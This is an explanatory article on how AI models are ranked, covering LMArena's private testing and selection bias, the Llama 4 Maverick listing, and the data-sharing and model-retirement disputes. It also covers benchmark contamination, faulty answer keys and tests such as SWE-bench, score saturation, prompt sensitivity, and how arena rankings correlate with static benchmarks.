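Singh and colleagues alleged that the site had an unstated policy of letting a few favoured companies test many versions and publish only the best score. LMArena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024, that any company could submit as many versions as the site had room for, and that large labs submitted more because they developed more. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues count only four for Cohere, all for their own experiments,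 but their count covers a shorter period and leaves out the image leaderboard.

The two sides agree that LMArena published results only for publicly available models, which LMArena wrote had always been its policy. A company that tested 27 versions and released one therefore learned 27 scores, while the public saw only one. The two sides disagree about whether every company knew it could test several versions. LMArena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that all providers may do so, which suggests that the existing policy had not made this clear.

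### The best of several scores

When a company enters several identical models and publishes only the highest score, luck makes that score too high on average. The expected gain is

standard error × expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution

where N is the number of models. With a standard error of 10 points, which corresponds to about 1,200 votes per model if there are no ties, the gains are as follows:

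| Identical models tested | Expected maximum | Expected gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few extra models, so a company can benefit without testing dozens. A 20-point gain raises the expected win rate against an equal opponent only from 50% to 53%, but it can change a model's rank a lot where scores are close together.

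LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The same formula gives nearly that figure if each model receives 3,000 votes and a third of them are ties, since the standard error is then about 5 points. The two sides therefore have little reason to disagree about how to calculate the gain from luck, but they do disagree about how many votes a score is based on and how much the versions differ.

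Singh and colleagues also simulated versions that differed in strength. The May 2025 text of their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one passage, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Testing more versions can't reduce the expected maximum, so the two figures can't both come from the same simulation. By the formula above, the first would need scores with a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second about 27. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily, so the simulated gain didn't measure anything about Chatbot Arena. The objection is sound, and neither figure is a reliable estimate of the real advantage. But the simulation's general point, that more private tests produce a higher best score, holds for any spread above zero.

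The researchers then tried it on the real site in March 2025, entering two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, without telling the organisers they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena pointed out that the margins of error, roughly 21 points either way, overlapped, so the scores were consistent with the two being equally strong.

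Both observations are correct. Two identical models with those margins would differ by 17 points or more over a quarter of the time, so the result is ordinary. But overlapping margins don't refute the complaint about selection, because choosing the higher score turns this kind of noise into an advantage. A company that published the 1069 and hid the 1052 would have gained 8.5 points over the average of the two without improving the model.

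A second test used two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Their margins of error also overlapped, but the gap was a little more than twice its standard error, so it was probably not all due to chance.

When versions differ in strength, the best score reflects both a real advantage and luck. If the true strengths of 27 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each measurement has a standard error of 10, the highest score will be about 45 points above the average version. About 36 of those points are real and 9 are luck. LMArena argues that any substantial gain must come from a better model, which is true of the 36 points if "better" means that the arena's voters would prefer that version again.

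A company with only one entry would still be at a disadvantage, because it would have to guess which of its versions voters would like, and on average it would miss out on those 36 points. Singh and colleagues simulated this with two families of models. The weaker family finished above the stronger one because its maker could test several versions while the other maker submitted just one.

### How new votes dilute luck

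LMArena also argued that selection bias quickly disappears because the site keeps collecting votes. If luck makes a model's score 20 points too high after 1,200 votes in private testing, another 1,200 votes reduce the excess to 10 points, and a total of 10,800 new votes reduces it to 2, while any real advantage remains.

This helps readers who check the ranking a month later, but companies announce their scores at launch. Before the audit, LMArena listed a privately tested model once it had 2,000 votes, counting those from the private test. All the votes behind a launch-day score could therefore come from the same test the company had used to choose that model.

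LMArena replied that it would mark such scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after the release, if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel. A company that tested exactly ten identical models, with 2,000 votes each, could still expect 10 to 12 points of luck in an unmarked score. Marking a score also doesn't remove the luck already in it. Using only votes cast after the choice of model would remove it immediately, but the margins of error would be wider for the first few days.

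### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, its announcement cited an arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, one of the Llama 4 models. That score put the experimental version second on the leaderboard. The downloadable Maverick was a different version. LMArena said, in the statement that Willison reproduced, that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental model for human preference. When LMArena put the downloadable version into battles, it came 32nd, more than 100 points below the experimental one.

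Luck among 27 tests can't explain such a large gap between the experimental version of Maverick and the released one. Length and formatting don't seem to explain most of it either, since the experimental version still ranked fifth under style control. Voters did prefer that version, but a business that chose Maverick because of its rank would have received a model those voters liked much less. The name on the leaderboard referred to a different model from the one released, so more votes would only have made the wrong model's score more precise.

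The case is also relevant to how far a company can raise its arena score by tuning. Cohere's experiment with arena data used an LLM judge, so it didn't test whether people would respond the same way. In Meta's case, people voted, and two versions of one model finished 30 places apart. Meta did not publish how it made the experimental version, so the gap can't be attributed to any particular kind of training. The votes also don't show whether that version's answers were more useful or only more likeable.

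LMArena responded that it was updating its leaderboard policies to make evaluations fair and reproducible. Weeks later, in its reply to the audit, it wrote that its policy had always been to publish results only for publicly available models. This claim is hard to reconcile with the listing of the experimental Maverick. Singh and colleagues make the more general criticism that nothing guaranteed that the model on the leaderboard was the one a company offered to customers.

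### Battles and data

Some models also appeared in many more battles than others. For each company, Singh and colleagues calculated the largest share of a single day's battles that any one of its models took part in. This was 34% for Google and OpenAI, 22.0% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka.

These maximums probably exaggerate the typical differences. If the 5,800 battles were spread evenly over three months, there were about 64 a day. A model with a true share of 20% would then vary by about 5 percentage points from day to day by chance alone, and its highest day would be well above 20%. This is the best-of-N effect again, but it can't plausibly account for a tenfold difference between Google and Reka.

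LMArena didn't deny the difference. It said that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience. Singh and colleagues understood the site's December 2024 policy as a commitment to consistent sampling, and urged LMArena to use the adaptive rule from the 2024 paper by Chiang and colleagues. That rule favours pairs with uncertain results, so it would produce slightly more precise rankings from the same number of votes, but visitors who came for free access to the best chatbots would prefer LMArena's approach.

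Appearing more often narrows the margin of error on a model's score and gives its maker more data. It doesn't directly raise the score, because the site can weight the votes to allow for uneven matching. By the audit's estimate, OpenAI received 20.4% of all arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, received 29.7% between them. Another 41 models with fully open-source licences received 8.9%.

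In its reply, LMArena said open models received 40.9% of the data, not 8.8%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions, since the audit's two open categories add up to 38.6%. Whether the open share was 38.6% or 40.9%, proprietary models received about three fifths of the data. There were about 119 proprietary models and 124 open ones, so the average proprietary model received roughly 1.7 times as much data as the average open one.

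Companies also differ in how much of this data they can see. A company that hosts its own model for the arena receives every prompt sent to the model. If another firm hosts it, the developer can request only 20% of the data from the model's battles, under the policy the audit describes. Private versions bring in more prompts. When Cohere went from one version to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. A company can train on those prompts, so a private test can help it improve its next model as well as choose the current one.

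### Retired models

By April 2025, 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. The published rule allowed a model to be retired after 3,000 votes if its series had two newer models "and/or" if more than three providers offered a better model at the same price or less. Singh and colleagues objected that outsiders couldn't tell whether one condition was enough, or which prices counted when the arena hosted many models for free. They also found retired models that didn't meet the stated conditions.

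LMArena retired 80% of proprietary models and about 88% of open ones. The difference is modest, but roughly 24 proprietary models and 14 open ones remained in regular use. LMArena agreed to explain retirement more clearly and to mark the models it had retired. Singh and colleagues accept that some turnover is unavoidable, because companies shut down old models and the site can't keep collecting votes on everything.

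A retired model keeps its old results, which can distort the ranking if visitors' prompts later change. Singh and colleagues showed this with a simulation of four models and two kinds of task. The first 1,000 battles consisted mostly of the first task and the next 1,000 mostly of the second. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second. Retiring D halfway through made B and C rank too high and A and D too low.

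A smaller example shows how this happens. It keeps the simulation's figures for B and D, uses invented figures for the other pairs, and gives each period only one task:

| Pair | First period | Second period | Full record if D stays | Full record if D leaves halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 25% | 80% | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| A beats D | 75% | 50% | 62.5% | 75% |
| B beats D | 90% | 20% | 55% | 90% |

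If D stays on the leaderboard and every pair has equal weight, the Bradley–Terry fit puts A about 29 points above B. If D is removed halfway through, B finishes about 27 points above A, because B keeps its 90% win rate against D and is never compared with D on the task where it would usually lose. A and B are the same in both cases, and A beats B 80% of the time on the prompts visitors now send.

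Retirement can also break the links between groups of models. In a second simulation, with seven models and 2,000 battles, Singh and colleagues found that the fitted scores ranked every model correctly when all pairs could meet, but misplaced four when only some pairs could. The fit has a unique answer only if, however the models are split into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other.

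These simulations show that retiring models can reorder a ranking, but they don't measure how much it reordered Chatbot Arena's. For most pairs of models, changes in language and topic on the real site probably produce much smaller swings than the simulated one from 90% to 20%. A real model also faces many opponents, so the removal of any one has less effect. But five sixths of the models had been retired, so much of the record behind the scores came from models that no longer faced current prompts. Refitting the scores without the older battles would test the effect directly, and LMArena had the data to do this.

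### Requests the site did not take up

Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish the score of every version tested, including private ones, and to limit each company to a fixed number of versions at a time, such as three. They also asked for fairer sampling and clear rules on retiring models. They proposed retiring the lowest 30% of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models separately, so that no group lost more than its share.

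LMArena's reply did not include plans to publish private scores or to limit how many private tests each company could run. Its April 2026 policy limits private testing overall by reserving at least a fifth of battles for public models only. That protects the supply of votes on public models, but one company could still run many more tests than another. Publishing every score would address the role of luck more directly, since readers could see whether a first-place score was the best of two results or of 27. But companies might then test less, because a weak score for an unfinished model could embarrass them, and the site would lose some of the early access that draws visitors.

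### Paying customers

At the time of the audit, LMArena was turning from a university project into a company. It raised $100 million in May 2025 and promised in the funding announcement to remain "a neutral, open, community-driven space". In January 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). HedgeCo's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports a further $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion, in a round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures.

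Arena's income comes from AI Evaluations, a service it introduced in September 2025. The Next Web reports that Arena uses the service to sell AI labs and other businesses detailed analyses of model performance, drawn from the arena's users. In *$100M in eight months*, Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, announced $100 million in annualized revenue in June 2026. That figure projects a recent rate of sales over a full year. Customers pay for what they use, so revenue could fall quickly if a few large labs bought fewer evaluations.

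Arena therefore ranks some of the companies that pay it. Angelopoulos describes the business as a way to keep the platform free and independent. Arena also has a reason to protect its reputation, because its ranking would be worth less to its customers if buyers suspected that it favoured those customers. Neither the audit nor these financial reports contain evidence that a payment has changed a score.

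Selling evaluations to labs makes it harder for Arena to accept the audit's main request, because those labs have an interest in keeping poor results private and Arena has reason to keep them as customers. Outsiders can check the arithmetic by rerunning the released ranking code on the published votes. But Singh and colleagues found that Arena removed battles involving private models from the data it released, so outsiders can't use this check to learn how many versions a company tried before it published one.

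## Tests of static benchmarks themselves

Anyone can read a published static benchmark, dispute its answer key, and test old and new models on it under the same conditions. An arena allows much less of this, because the visitors who judged its battles have left and the site keeps some battles private. But published questions can easily end up in training data.

### Contamination

Developers who want to keep test questions out of training data usually search the data for long runs of matching words. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) points out that this can miss paraphrased or translated questions. Outsiders rarely have the training data, so they look for signs in a model's behaviour that it was trained on the test questions. *LastingBench* (2025) describes two such checks. One compares the model's confidence on original and rewritten questions, and the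 other compares its benchmark results with its results on a similar reference test.

Another method hides one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to reproduce it. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, used this test and a second one, which hid a word in the question, on 513 MMLU questions with six models. On average, at least one of the tests flagged 72.5% of the questions as memorised. That figure is almost certainly too high, because people can often fill in a missing word in a sentence they have never seen, and wrong options often follow a pattern (if the others are 10, 20 and 30, the hidden one is probably 40). *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that three leading models sometimes guessed hidden options even in newly written questions, though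 much less often than in existing benchmarks. The success rate on new questions is therefore a better baseline than zero.

Researchers can also use fresh questions to measure how much contamination raises scores. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, using a matching set, GSM1k, that people wrote without help from language models. When 19 other people saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new set was no harder and may have been slightly easier.

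Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, and most of the Phi and Mistral models did consistently worse. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to lose more accuracy, which suggests that some had partly memorised the test. But memorisation didn't account for most of their success, since Phi-2 lost 6% and still solved more than half of the new problems. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough at arithmetic that having seen the questions made no difference. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation, because only Mistral's largest model avoided the drop seen in the rest of its family, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

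Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, altered existing problems instead. They took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, and had doctoral students write two variants of each. The simple variant mostly changes the numbers, so the original method still works. The hard variant changes as few words as possible but requires a different method. Some of the results, as percentages of problems solved, were:

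| Model | Original | Simple variant | Hard variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

MetaMath-13B's scores show the pattern expected from memorisation. The model solved 32.3% of the original problems drawn from the part of MATH that developers may use for training, but only 7.3% of simple variants of those problems and 5.2% of the originals from the test part. The strongest models did not show this pattern, and o1-mini's small gain on the simple variants amounts to two problems.

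All the models did much worse on the hard variants, but those problems are harder by design, so the drop can't all be due to memory. One original problem is to find the probability that three people chosen at random from a round table of ten were sitting next to each other, which is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three give presentations in a set order and the second presenter must sit between the other two, which makes the answer 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this wrong in half of 20 attempts, and about 30% of those errors came from solving the original problem instead. The researchers also examined a sample of 20 of o1-mini's errors across the hard set and attributed 40% of them to this kind of memory. A model may apply a familiar method where it no longer works, even if it hasn't memorised an answer.

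A larger and newer model, the tuned Kimi-K2, had a similar drop. Munjal and colleagues found that it solved 94.2% of Math-500 within twenty attempts but only 76.3% of the hard variants. But Math-500 also includes easier problems, so this comparison exaggerates the effect of the alterations.

The evidence from rewording MMLU is weaker. Reddy and Karmakar had GPT-4o rewrite 100 questions so that they described their subject indirectly instead of naming it. The six models' average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5%, but an indirect question can simply be harder, and GPT-4o's own score didn't fall. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, scored only 29.2% on the original wording, which is close to guessing and suggests a fault in how the program read its answers. The researchers also estimate that contamination adds about 4 points to MMLU scores, but they calculated this by multiplying accuracy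 by the share of questions they found online and by a fixed factor of 0.4, rather than measuring it.

Contamination matters most for choosing a chatbot if it affects some models more than others. It seems to do so in forecasting, where a model may already know how an event turned out. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that models were up to 0.26 more accurate on events from before their training data ended. On later events, the lead of models that run on companies' servers over models that run locally shrank from 35.8% to 8.9%. The top of the ranking changed less in *FrontierOR* (2026), a benchmark of 180 optimisation tasks drawn from research papers. Given only the papers' titles, Claude Fable 5 described the problems and methods well enough to suggest that it knew 57.2% of the papers. When the researchers removed every task that any model might have known, leaving 74, some models in the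 middle changed places but the leaders stayed the same.

### Hidden and renewed questions

Testers increasingly keep their questions secret, which is the most obvious protection. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models independently, gave hidden test sets more weight in its main index in September 2026 to make the index harder to game. But secrecy stops outsiders from finding errors in the questions. It is also incomplete, because testing a model that only its company can run requires sending the questions to that company's servers. Zhang and colleagues thought that companies typically don't train on such data, but held back a few extra problems in case they were wrong. They also promised to publish the whole set by June 2025, or sooner if three unrelated open models reached 95%.

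Writing new questions regularly avoids relying on secrecy but takes more work. Annotators wrote 2,108 problems to produce the 1,205 in GSM1k, because the researchers discarded any that failed a check or made the new set less like the old one. These were school problems, which are much easier to write and check than research questions. New editions also make scores from different years hard to compare, since a lower score may mean only that the new questions are harder. Testers can solve this by also giving the new edition to old models, if those models are still available.

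### Wrong answers in the key

Researchers can use an answer key to check correctness without asking whether anyone liked the answer, but only if the key is right. Aryo Gema and others rechecked 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each subject, and estimated that 6.49% of all questions in the test contain an error. More than half of the virology questions they checked had one. Such errors matter little when models score 40%, but when scores exceed 90%, they may account for much of the gap between a leading model and a perfect score.

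Harder questions are also harder to check. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of expert questions across dozens of subjects, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI made because leading models had passed 90% on MMLU. In April 2025, Scale AI removed questions with errors that people had reported for a reward, as well as questions that a web search could easily answer, and replaced some of them from a reserve.

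In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) still found many problems in the remaining 2,500 questions. Experts reviewed each question and its answer, and compared the answer with those of several leading models that had attempted the question eight times. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143, and could not settle the other 689, some of which need specialist knowledge that the reviewers lacked.

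Eight models scored an average of 7 to 10 points higher on the revised test, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. If their scores changed only on those questions, about a quarter of the scored questions must have been faulty. The researchers work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and their method could introduce bias. Experts who have seen the leading models' answers may be more likely to notice errors where the models disagree with the answer key than where the models give the same wrong answer as the key. The higher scores are therefore partly due to corrected errors and perhaps partly due to how the reviewers looked for them.

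The makers have since issued a refined version of 1,000 questions, HLE-Diamond, which Artificial Analysis uses in the current version of its index.

### Checking answers by running them

Programming benchmarks can replace the answer key with a program that checks whether the model's code works. SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, gives a model a real bug report from an open-source project and asks it to fix the code. Hidden tests check that the bug is gone and nothing else has broken. The task is much closer to real work than a multiple-choice exam, and a model can't pass by writing a persuasive explanation of code that fails.

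The tests also need checking, however. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports on a second audit, which covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve reliably. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct solutions for lacking details that were missing from the task description. One of these tests fails any solution that doesn't create a function called `get_annotation`. Other tests checked for extra features that weren't in the description.

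At least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks are faulty, though the 59.4% error rate applies only to the difficult tasks that the audit covered. A model that solved all the tasks except these 82 would score 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Further progress could therefore come largely from passing faulty tests, and knowing the original solutions helps with that. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning on one of them mentioned that a parameter the hidden tests required had appeared in a later release of the software. When OpenAI tested directly for memorization, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced parts of some original fixes.

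OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents supervised by a researcher found faults in 27.4% of the 731 public tasks, and human engineers found faults in 34.1%. Yet the best model's score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are faulty, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the faulty ones. Some of the faulty tests are too lenient rather than too strict, and pass an incomplete fix because they don't check all the conditions it should meet.

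OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately for benchmarks, and acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources. AI agents may reduce the work of checking these tasks. In the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the agents worked inside each project, ran its tests and looked at why models had failed. Their verdicts were somewhat more cautious than the engineers'.

### Scores near the floor or ceiling

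A question helps to separate two models only if one gets it right and the other gets it wrong. This seldom happens on a very easy test, where both get nearly everything right, or on a very hard one, where both get nearly everything wrong. The table compares a model with a stronger one whose odds of answering correctly are twice as high. The last column shows how many questions it takes for the 95% margin of error to equal the gap between their scores, assuming the two models' answers are independent.

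| Weaker model | Stronger model | Gap (points) | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5.8% | 2.8 | about 400 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 | about 65 |
| 97% | 98.5% | 1.5 | about 780 |

Detecting the same difference in ability between two chatbots takes about twelve times as many questions when their scores are near the ceiling as when they are in the middle of the range. Even with that many questions, an error rate of a few per cent in the answer key would be larger than the gap between their scores. Near the floor of a multiple-choice test, lucky guesses also hide the difference.

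The best score on Humanity's Last Exam was 8% when the test came out in early 2025, and Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since Claude Fable 5.2 had tools and the test had changed in the meantime, but most of the rise must be real. The remaining room for improvement is harder to judge, because the test's unresolved and faulty questions put the highest achievable score somewhere below 100%.

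A test can also fail to separate the leading models when they score near the middle of its range. In Artificial Analysis' undated 2026 listing, *Humanity's Last Exam*, the top three entries score 55.5%, 54.9% and 54.4%. With 2,500 questions, each score would have a margin of error of about 2 points. The second and third entries are the same model, Claude Opus 5, at different effort settings.

Testers can easily detect saturation. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and excluded four on which the best model barely beat the median one. The usual remedy is to replace the test. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, from its index in September 2026 and added longer tasks that resemble office work. But each replacement restarts the record of progress, and the rise in scores on SWE-Bench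 Pro shows that a new test may soon need replacing too.

### Prompts, options and graders

Two laboratories can give the same model the same questions and publish different scores. In 2024, Norah Alzahrani and others found that small changes to MMLU that don't affect what a model knows, such as reordering the answer options or reading the model's answer differently, could move a model by up to eight places in a ranking.

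Desai and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared their rankings with earlier ones from HELM, whose prompts, unlike theirs, included solved examples. On ten benchmarks the two rankings agreed fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.74. On four that required models to write out an answer in an exact format, the average was only 0.25. The comparison included just three models, though, so these averages could change considerably if two models swapped places on one test.

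The choice of marking program changed the size of the gap between the base and tuned Qwen3-14B, and it can also reverse a close result. In the same tests by Munjal and colleagues, the tuned Kimi-K2 scored 0.4 points above its base model with one program and 0.4 points below it with the other.

Testers can measure how sensitive a static benchmark is to format by holding the questions fixed and changing only the format. Bean and colleagues recommend including reworded versions of questions and checking any program that extracts answers. Testing four orders of the options with three versions of the prompt, for example, takes twelve runs of every question, but the extra runs are worthwhile when a ranking depends on gaps of a point or two.

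### What the scores measure

A benchmark could have fresh questions, a perfect answer key and a stable format, and still measure something other than what its name suggests. In the review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues, 78.2% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were of contested ideas such as harmlessness. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that their benchmark was a valid measure. For 12.3% of the benchmarks, the makers took questions only from data that was easy to get. These counts are approximate, because two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately, but the gaps are too large to be explained by how reviewers read a few papers.

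GSM8K is one of the better benchmarks. Bean and colleagues judge it a generally valid test of school mathematics because its makers wrote new problems and said clearly what the problems require. They are more doubtful about using it as evidence of general logical reasoning. A model can fail a problem because it misread the story or made an arithmetic mistake, and the score doesn't distinguish these errors from bad reasoning.

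Desai and colleagues tested whether benchmarks with different labels measure different abilities. If reasoning and knowledge benchmarks measure different abilities, two reasoning tests should rank models more alike than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do, but they often don't. The researchers also predicted each model's results on some questions from its results on others, using either one ability score for both tests or a separate score for each. Separate scores improved the predictions by only 0.011 for a reasoning test paired with a knowledge test and by 0.016 for two reasoning tests, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

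Given this result, a company shouldn't count high scores on a reasoning test and a knowledge test as two independent pieces of evidence for a model. But the result doesn't prove that knowledge and reasoning are the same ability. The models ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, and larger models tend to be better at everything, much as older children tend to be better at both reading and arithmetic. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't adjust for general ability.

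The method can detect clear differences. Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests and tests of whether it refuses harmless ones needed separate scores, which gave an improvement of 0.062. Models that did well on one kind of test tended to do badly on the other.

Across tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. For example, the rankings from a multiple-choice refusal test were closer to those from other multiple-choice tests than to those from refusal tests scored by an LLM judge. Differences in scoring may therefore explain part of any disagreement between MMLU and MT-Bench.

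BBQ is a safety test meant to measure social bias, but it seems to be mislabeled. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that the text gives no way to know. A model might choose John because of a stereotype or because it reads carelessly, and models' accuracy on BBQ tracked their results on reasoning tests more closely than their results on other bias tests. Companies often report no other measure of bias for their recent commercial releases. Desai and colleagues have published their data, so the maker of a new benchmark can run some of the same models and check, with fairly little computing, whether the benchmark measures what its label claims. The original study took about 1,050 hours on advanced processors.

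### Finding a weakness

A static benchmark also shows which questions a model got wrong. In one study of MATH, a model with an overall score of 54% scored from 27% to 74% depending on the topic. A developer can use that information directly, whereas a lost arena battle shows only that someone preferred the other answer.

Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, tried to find weaknesses without relying on topics chosen in advance. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features and gives each a description, such as "Cooking time durations in recipe instructions". For each feature, they calculated

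score = sum of (mark on each question × activity of the feature) / sum of activity

so questions that strongly activate the feature count most. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, did well on features to do with programming and offering help. It did badly on features to do with time, palindromes and politely turning down inappropriate requests.

The same features can show what a benchmark leaves out. Ten widely used benchmarks together failed to activate 314 of the features, including one for an assistant explaining why it needs more information. SWE-bench had little on compilers or computer security, which is unsurprising because none of its twelve source projects deals with either. MMLU had gaps in history, including the Arab Spring and the Cuban Missile Crisis.

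A low score on a feature may only mean that the feature appears in difficult questions, and the method can't find a gap in something the model doesn't represent at all. But a developer can check a suspected weakness by writing more questions about it and giving them to every model. With an arena, the developer would have to wait for enough visitors to ask about a topic such as compilers, and rely on them to notice which answer was wrong.

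## How closely arena rankings and benchmark scores agree

Arenas and static benchmarks have different faults, so researchers often check one against the other. They score the same models both ways and calculate the correlation, which is 1 if the two sets of scores rise together in a straight line, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one falls steadily as the other rises. Published correlations with Chatbot Arena often exceed 0.9. However, a correlation this high can result almost entirely from the choice of models, so it doesn't prove that a benchmark measures what voters like.

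### What a correlation can show

Suppose eight imaginary models take a chemistry exam and also compete in an arena where hardly anyone asks about chemistry:

| Model | Exam (%) | Arena score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 1440 |
| B | 91 | 1460 |
| C | 90 | 1470 |
| D | 89 | 1450 |
| E | 70 | 1300 |
| F | 55 | 1200 |
| G | 40 | 1100 |
| H | 25 | 1000 |

The correlation between exam marks and arena scores is above 0.99 across all eight models but −0.4 among the top four, where the model with the best exam mark has the lowest arena score. Nearly all of the agreement comes from the weaker models, because a small model with little training tends to be bad at chemistry and at most other things. People usually have to choose between models like A and C, which the exam and the arena rank in opposite orders, rather than between models like A and H.

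The figure also depends on the formula. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation uses the scores themselves, while Spearman's correlation uses only the ranks and comes to 0.83 here. Kendall's tau counts pairs of models:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

The exam and the arena put 24 of the 28 pairs in the same order and 4 in opposite orders, so tau is (24 − 4)/28, or 0.71. All four disagreements are among the top four models. Tau tends to be lower than the other two, but it is easy to interpret because (tau + 1)/2 is the share of pairs on which the rankings agree, here 86%.

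### Benchmarks built to predict votes

In 2024, several groups tried to predict arena rankings cheaply. AlpacaEval has an LLM judge compare each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model. Yann Dubois and others corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers, and reported that AlpacaEval's Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Jinjie Ni and others reported a correlation of 0.96 for MixEval, which matches real questions from the web with similar ones in existing static benchmarks.

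MixEval uses answer keys, so its result suggests that ordinary benchmark rankings differed from voters' rankings partly because of the choice of questions, not because the benchmarks were graded for correctness. This evidence is fairly weak because the correlations came from mixtures of weak and strong models.

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which introduced Arena-Hard, found that MT-Bench had a Spearman correlation of 0.899 with the arena but agreed with it far less by a stricter measure. This measure credits a benchmark for a pair of models only if its margins of error clearly separate them, in the same order as the arena. MT-Bench's agreement was only 22.6%, while Arena-Hard, which cost about $20 to run, reached 90.8%. With just 80 questions, MT-Bench put the models in roughly the same order as the arena but could seldom separate two close ones.

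The stricter measure also depends on which models are compared. *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (2024) compared ten models and found 75.5% agreement with the arena for Arena-Hard and 64.4% for the length-corrected AlpacaEval. The arena's votes clearly separated all 45 pairs of models. Arena-Hard separated 36, so most of its shortfall came from pairs it couldn't separate rather than pairs it put in the wrong order.

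### Predicting preference from standard benchmarks

Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, tested whether ordinary benchmarks predict which answers people prefer. They ran four Llama 2 chat models, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, on 160 benchmarks, counting MMLU's subjects separately. They paid 2,104 people to compare the models' answers with GPT-3.5's on 11,291 single prompts and 2,081 longer conversations. Most benchmarks correlated strongly with the human ratings, and some MMLU subjects, such as nutrition and sociology, were among the best predictors.

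This is compatible with the 2023 claim that MMLU misses what users value, because that claim was about tuning. Meta had tuned all four models in much the same way, so they differed mainly in size. MMLU can track the improvement that comes from a larger model and still miss some of the improvement from tuning.

Four models are also too few to support much more than this. Two unrelated rankings of four models match exactly one time in 24, so about 7 of the 160 benchmarks would match any given human rating by luck. We should therefore expect every kind of rating to correlate with some benchmark, as the researchers found. With four models, there also can't be more than three underlying dimensions, so we should expect their finding that three account for all the correlations.

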